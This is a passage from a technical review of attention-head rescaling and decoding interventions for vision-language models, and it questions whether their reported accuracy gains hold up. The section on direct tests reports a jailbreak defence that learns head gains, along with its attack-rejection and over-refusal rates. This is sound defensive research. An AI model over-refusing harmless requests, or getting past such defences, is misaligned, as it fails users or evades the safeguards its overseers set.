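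$$\ell' = \gamma\,\ell_{\text{original}} - (\gamma - 1)\,\ell_{\text{distorted}}$$

Suppose a photo shows a dog but no frisbee, and the model gives "frisbee" a score of 4.2 and "dog" 4.0. With a distorted copy of the photo, "frisbee" gets 4.0 and "dog" drops to 2.0. With γ = 1.5, the new scores are 4.3 for "frisbee" and 5.0 for "dog", so the model correctly answers "dog". PAI's second step works the same way but removes the image instead of distorting it.

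This method needs no access to heads and no training data. Its main drawback is that the model must run a second time for every word. It can also increase hallucination. In tests by Liu and colleagues, VCD reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with hallucinated objects from 58.2% to 51.8%, but increased MiniGPT-4's from 32.7% to 34.8%. They suggest that in long responses the uncertainty from the distorted image sometimes leads to more hallucination.

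### Data, cost and settings

| Method | Data needed | Extra running cost | Settings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by depth and attention (Lu and colleagues) | Questions for tuning | 0–5%, but needs the attention table | 6 | Amplifies errors and unrelated functions |
| InstaBoost | Examples for tuning | Small | 1 | Neglects the rest of the prompt |
| PAI | Images for tuning | About 2.6 times the time per word | Strength of each step, choice of layers | Leaves out real objects, then breaks down |
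| ITI, CAST | Tens to thousands of labelled examples | Almost none | Number of heads, strength | Adds the same content to every input |
| Head Pursuit | A word list and sample inputs | Almost none | Number of heads, gain | Promotes words that may be false |
| Gated attention | Full training | Under 2% | None after training | Cannot be added to a finished model |
| VCD | None | About 2.7 times the time per word | Contrast strength, amount of distortion | Penalises correct words |

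### Tests on the same model

Li, Ye and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for vision-language models. They tested five methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including OPERA, which penalises a suspicious attention pattern while the model searches for the best sentence, and VTI, which shifts the hidden states of whole layers:

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy on POPE's hardest questions | Captions with a hallucinated object |
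|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 52.8% |
| VCD | Word scores | 80.9% | 51.0% |
| OPERA | Word scores | 81.2% | 45.6% |
| PAI | Attention and word scores | 83.2% | 38.3% |
| VTI | Hidden states | 82.6% | 36.9% |
| CAST | Head outputs | 84.3% | 34.6% |

The three methods that change the model's internal processing did better than the two that change only word scores. The order among those three is less certain. CAST leads PAI by only about one point on POPE's hardest questions. It leads by about 3 to 3.5 points on the two easier sets, but its developers chose its settings using POPE. PAI's caption score also differs widely between experiments. It is 38.3% here but was 24.8% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a much larger gap than the unmodified model's (52.8% here and 46.6% there).

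None of these comparisons includes a moderate gain like the one Lu and colleagues use. VCD appears both here and in their study, but we cannot use it to compare results across the two. It raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by 2 to 4 points, depending on the type of question, but raised that of the three reasoning models by only 0.2 points on average. A method that helps a model name objects may do little for a model that has to reason about them, so we cannot infer from CAST's lead over VCD whether CAST would beat rescaling on mathematical problems.

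## How reliable is rescaling as a way to change behaviour?

Rescaling attention heads can change what a model does, but published evidence does not yet show that amplifying "perception" and "reasoning" heads reliably makes models more accurate. Scaling factors learned from examples work well for at least one narrower goal, refusing harmful requests. However, an attempt to make small models more careful by turning heads down failed. Stricter tests of related methods also found that much of their benefit came from a bias towards "yes" or a change in how the model picks its next word.

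### Five tests of reliability

A higher benchmark score is only a start. To be reliable, an intervention should also meet these conditions:

- The improvement appears on questions that played no part in choosing the settings.
- It carries over to other tasks and models without a new search.
- It is larger than the improvement from applying the same gains to random heads in the same layers, or to all heads.
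- Other abilities, including fluent writing, do not get noticeably worse.
- The effect changes predictably as the gain rises.

Random heads show whether the choice of heads matters. Amplifying all heads shows whether larger attention outputs help by themselves.

A single random set of heads is a poor control. In their steering test, Kadir and Sonntag scored each set of heads by how much more likely the right answer was when the heads attended to the correct picture rather than a wrong one. The best chosen set scored 0.17. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the chosen heads look either very effective or useless.

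### How tuning can produce a gain from noise

Suppose a model answers 60% of 300 questions correctly. Rescaling has no real effect on its accuracy, but it switches 36 answers between right and wrong, and each switch is equally likely to go either way. The measured change in accuracy is the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by 300. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{36}}{300} = 0.02$$

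or 2 points. A researcher who tests one setting will see no gain on average. One who tests many settings and keeps the best will usually see a gain:

| Independent settings tried | Average apparent gain, 300 questions | Average apparent gain, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 150 | 5.3 points | 2.9 points |

These figures come from the expected maximum of independent random draws from a normal distribution, which is 1.74 standard deviations above the mean for 15 draws and 2.65 for 150. Real settings are not independent, because moving a layer boundary by one leaves most of the selected heads the same, so 150 settings may behave more like 15. Even then, the best setting would show an apparent gain of 3.5 points on 300 questions by chance.

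On new questions, the winning setting's expected gain would drop back to zero. The new test also has to be large enough. If rescaling switches 12% of answers, as in this example, the test needs about 590 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level.

Lu and colleagues tried more than 150 boundary settings and more than 24 ways of setting the gains. They report a 27.4% difference between the best and worst boundaries, which they interpret as evidence of clear functional boundaries in the model. But in the example above, the best and worst of 150 useless settings would score about 65.3% and 54.7% on average, a relative difference of 19%. A large spread is therefore not evidence of functional boundaries until we know how much of it is noise.

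Lu and colleagues report no separate tuning data. Choosing settings by their average over several benchmarks reduces the gain that selection can produce by chance, because a setting has to get lucky on several benchmarks at once. With three benchmarks of 300 questions each, this apparent gain falls to 2.0 points for 15 settings and 3.1 for 150. Selection could therefore explain part of the 4.2-point average improvement, but the size of that part depends on how many answers each setting switched, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

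### Why a larger gain is not simply a larger effect

Normalisation, as noted earlier, divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose a head writes 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 4 in a perpendicular direction. For simplicity, let normalisation scale the total length to 1. With gain g, the part that points towards the answer becomes

$$\frac{3g}{\sqrt{(3g)^2 + 4^2}}$$

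| Gain | Answer direction before normalisation | Answer direction after | Everything else after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Doubling the gain increases the answer signal by 39% instead of 100%. It also shrinks everything else in the stream by 31%, including information that later layers may need.

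The same increase in gain can also have a large effect on a later attention head at one strength and almost none at another, because the head's attention weights come from softmax. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by 5g − 6. Raising the gain g from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the first token's weight from 0.27 to 0.50, but raising it from 1.8 to 2.0 increases the weight only from 0.95 to 0.98.

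A real head usually contributes a much smaller share of the stream than this one, so the response to a slight change in one head should be close to linear. But Lu and colleagues amplify dozens of heads across up to 25 layers, and each layer reads a stream that earlier gains have altered. Self-repair adds a further response that may counteract the change.

The strength of the rescaling can also affect how chosen heads compare with random ones. Kadir and Sonntag used a strength so high that it almost completely overrode where the heads attended. A small trial at a lower strength suggested that several of their chosen sets steer better than random ones. A fair test would therefore compare chosen and random heads at several strengths.

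### Direct tests of head gains

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides the best evidence that rescaling heads can work. The method learns which heads to scale, and by how much, to defend a model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it answer harmful requests). On average, the five defended models rejected 96.6% of attacks and answered 97.7% of harmless requests. On a separate measure of over-refusal, they wrongly refused 10.1% of the time.

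Scaling each head's output by one factor worked slightly better than scaling each number in it separately. Separate factors, which can also change the output's direction, gave about the same protection but raised over-refusal to 12.7%.

The number of heads mattered more. Scaling 1% of heads stopped 81.7% of attacks and scaling 20% stopped 98.1%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 98.5% to 97.2%. Protection was best when the method scaled about 20–30% of heads and generally declined beyond that. These results show that gains can control a behaviour when a method learns them from examples of that behaviour. But refusing is a simpler change than reasoning correctly, because the model does not have to work out a new answer.

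Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tested whether gains below 1, applied just before the output matrix as in Lu and colleagues' method, could make two small text models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, hedge when appropriate or check their own answers. In Gemma, hedging did not change but the quality of the content fell by 7 points, and self-checking moved in the wrong direction. The only apparent success was in Qwen's hedging, which responded irregularly to the gain and moved in the wrong direction when the test was repeated with a different random seed.

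In Qwen, the chosen heads' outputs for right and wrong answers differed by more than 1.3 standard deviations along one direction, which looked promising, but the average outputs were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.998. Rescaling a head scales the large shared part along with the small difference, so it is a poor way to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sadasivan limits the conclusion to the models, behaviours and point of intervention tested. The experiment provides little evidence about whether amplifying heads helps a larger vision-language model.

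There is also an independent test of SPIN, which turns down heads that attend little to the image and reselects them as the model writes. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, ran it on 400 photographs with three limits on caption length. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object:

| Maximum length | Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPIN |
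|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| 80 tokens | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| 128 tokens | 51.3% | 47.5% |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 5 points either way, so SPIN shows no clear benefit or harm. Sandhu and colleagues limit this finding to their own test conditions. It is still a reason for caution about Lu and colleagues' method, which also chooses heads by their attention to the image. However, SPIN attenuates heads, so the result does not show what amplifying them would do.

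### Side effects that a benchmark can miss

The length limit changed LLaVA's hallucination rate far more than SPIN did. Longer captions give a model more chances to mention something that is not in the image, so a method can appear to reduce hallucination just by shortening captions.

Sandhu and colleagues' own method partly does this. It trains a small add-on for 32 heads and lowers the scores of object words when those heads attend too little to the image. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 37% to 23%, but the average caption also shrank from 61 to 30 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Shorter captions do not explain the whole improvement. With a 128-token limit, the method's captions averaged 44 words and 21.5% mentioned an absent object, compared with 50 words and 28% for the unmodified model with a 64-token limit.

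Length limits can also distort tests of reasoning. Before testing head gains, Sadasivan trained a small model to be more careful, and its score on a coding benchmark seemed to rise by 15.3 points when the test cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 8 points below the original. Lu and colleagues test models that write long chains of reasoning, so it would be useful to check their results with a higher limit too.

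Interventions can also make a model's writing more repetitive. *HaloProbe* (2026) compared 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after an intervention on attention weights. Redundancy in pairs of neighbouring words rose by 64%, even though the model always chose its most likely next word. An object-hallucination score would not penalise this repetition. The intervention changed where heads attend, not the size of their outputs, so researchers would have to test separately whether rescaling heads has the same effect.

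### What the re-evaluations of contrastive decoding found

Contrastive decoding is the clearest example of a popular method whose gains had another cause. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on POPE, where the correct answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no".

They compared it with two tricks that have nothing to do with seeing better. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on randomly chosen absent objects and on harder, adversarially chosen ones:

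| Method | Random: accuracy | Random: "yes" answers | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Prompt favouring "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

The unmodified model says "yes" too rarely, so almost any change that makes it say "yes" more often can help. The second trick beat VCD on the random set. On the adversarial set, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers above 50% and lowered accuracy.

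Another part of the improvement came from how the model picks words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities. VCD includes a rule that removes improbable words before sampling, which brings sampling close to greedy decoding. When Yin and colleagues applied this rule without the contrast, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, compared with 2.0 for full VCD. They conclude that the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

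Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to captions and newer models. These are the shares of captions with a hallucinated object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
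| Sampling with only the rule | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best in all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast in LLaVA with random noise of similar size, the rate was 51.4%, also better than VCD's.

They then found that VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers on POPE further towards "yes". Adding the same constant on every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions, but tuning one number on so many questions can explain very little of the gain.

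None of this shows that head gains fail, because rescaling does not subtract one prediction from another. But it does suggest that Lu and colleagues could add a control by reporting how often the model says "yes". Answers on HallusionBench are yes or no, and they report accuracy and F1 but not this rate. In both of their examples described earlier, on Texas and on Brezhnev, rescaling turned a wrong "yes" into a correct "no", which a general shift towards "no" would also have done.

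### Lessons from steering vectors

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024; not the Tan behind *HydraHead*) found substantial limits to steering vectors, the fixed vectors that methods such as ITI add to a model's activations. According to a 2026 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the vectors' effect in their tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat varied greatly between inputs, and on a significant share of inputs it was the opposite of what they intended. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes". The vectors also had less effect when the researchers added instructions to the prompt.

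Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven types had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions.

Rescaling a head may work better than adding a fixed vector because the head's output still depends on the input. With either method, though, an average improvement can hide new errors. If a method raises accuracy by 4 percentage points on 300 questions, the model gets 12 more right overall. The method could have fixed 12 answers and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 48. A user might accept only the first result, so researchers should report how many answers were fixed and how many were broken.

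Rescaling should also be compared with simple alternatives, because *AxBench* (2025), the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, concluded that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled examples to select and name the autoencoder's features, steering with those features came close to the benchmark's fine-tuned reference model. The original result may therefore be due more to poor feature selection than to the steering method. Similarly, if amplifying heads chosen by attention fails, amplifying heads chosen in a better way might still work.

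### Finding a component and finding where to intervene

Lu and colleagues assume that the heads they locate for a function are the ones to amplify. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged the same assumption about changing facts stored in language models. The component that a causal test identifies is not necessarily the best one to edit. The paper also argues that a successful edit does not settle whether editing works better where the localisation result is stronger, whether the behaviour can change without editing that component, or whether another component would be a better choice.

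More recent results suggest that the answers depend on how researchers choose the heads. Choosing them by attention has worked poorly. Kadir and Sonntag found that image attention explained only 3% of the variation in how well 240 random sets of heads steered the model. Image attention did not identify the heads the model needed, either. Stopping the 100 heads with the highest image attention from reading the image had almost no effect on the correct answer's probability, unlike doing the same to the best sets. However, Kadir and Sonntag drew heads from the whole model, while Lu and colleagues look for perception heads only in early layers.

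Choosing heads by their effect on the output has worked better. *COMPASS* chose heads this way for mathematics, and they clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers. Sandhu and colleagues shortlisted heads by attention, then kept the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of hallucinated words. After they trained those heads, 10% of captions for 200 images mentioned an absent object, compared with 40% when they trained random heads in the same layers. Yet with the same type of add-on, the figure was 26.5% on their main set of 400 images. The difference between 10% and 26.5% is too large to be chance, so the conditions probably differed and the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both studies also changed more than the heads' gain, so they don't show whether amplification alone would have the same advantage.

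### Can rescaling be useful if the explanation is wrong?

Supporters of rescaling can accept many of these criticisms and still defend it as practical. It requires no retraining, and setting every gain back to 1 restores the original model exactly. *ASGuard* (2025) points out that when the heads and factors are fixed, the factors can be multiplied into the output matrix, so the modified model needs no extra computation to run. This does not work for Lu and colleagues' method because the heads it selects can change from token to token.

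Methods that need no training can still need data. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang who checked ablation code) reviews 116 works and counts using labelled examples to choose settings as part of a method's preparation. Of the review's 44 core methods, 12 need some calibration of this kind. Anyone applying rescaling to a new model would probably have to repeat this calibration, since Lu and colleagues' settings differ between models.

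Rescaling can be useful even if the explanation for it is wrong. Researchers can show that it is useful by finding an improvement on new questions that outweighs the side effects, but to show that it works *because* it strengthens perception and reasoning, they also need to rule out other explanations. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises work on image attention for treating any reduction in hallucination as proof that the model had attended too little to the image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found similar image attention for real and hallucinated objects, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. Raising image attention can still reduce hallucination, as PAI did, but it may help for some other reason.

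Lu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations and attributed about 16% to perceptual bias, 20% to reasoning drift and 10% to both. If these groups do not overlap, more than half of the cases fit neither of the failures the method is meant to correct.

*Spread Too Thin* (2026) tests both whether rescaling helps and why. Vision transformers become less accurate on images much larger than those they trained on, and multiplying all attention scores by a constant recovers some of the loss. The researchers reported accuracy for public models on half of the data, which they had set aside for evaluation, and then tested three explanations for the improvement. To test one, they raised the scores of tokens that the enlargement had not duplicated. As a control, they gave the same increase to randomly chosen image patches, which did not improve accuracy. They also left heads that attend mostly to neighbouring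 patches out of the rescaling. This reduced the benefit in public models by 4.4 points, so part of the benefit came through those heads.

If amplifying random heads produced the same 4.2-point improvement, the perceive-then-reason explanation would lose its main support from rescaling, but the method would become simpler. Users could amplify a fixed set of heads, merge the gains into the weights, and avoid computing the attention table.
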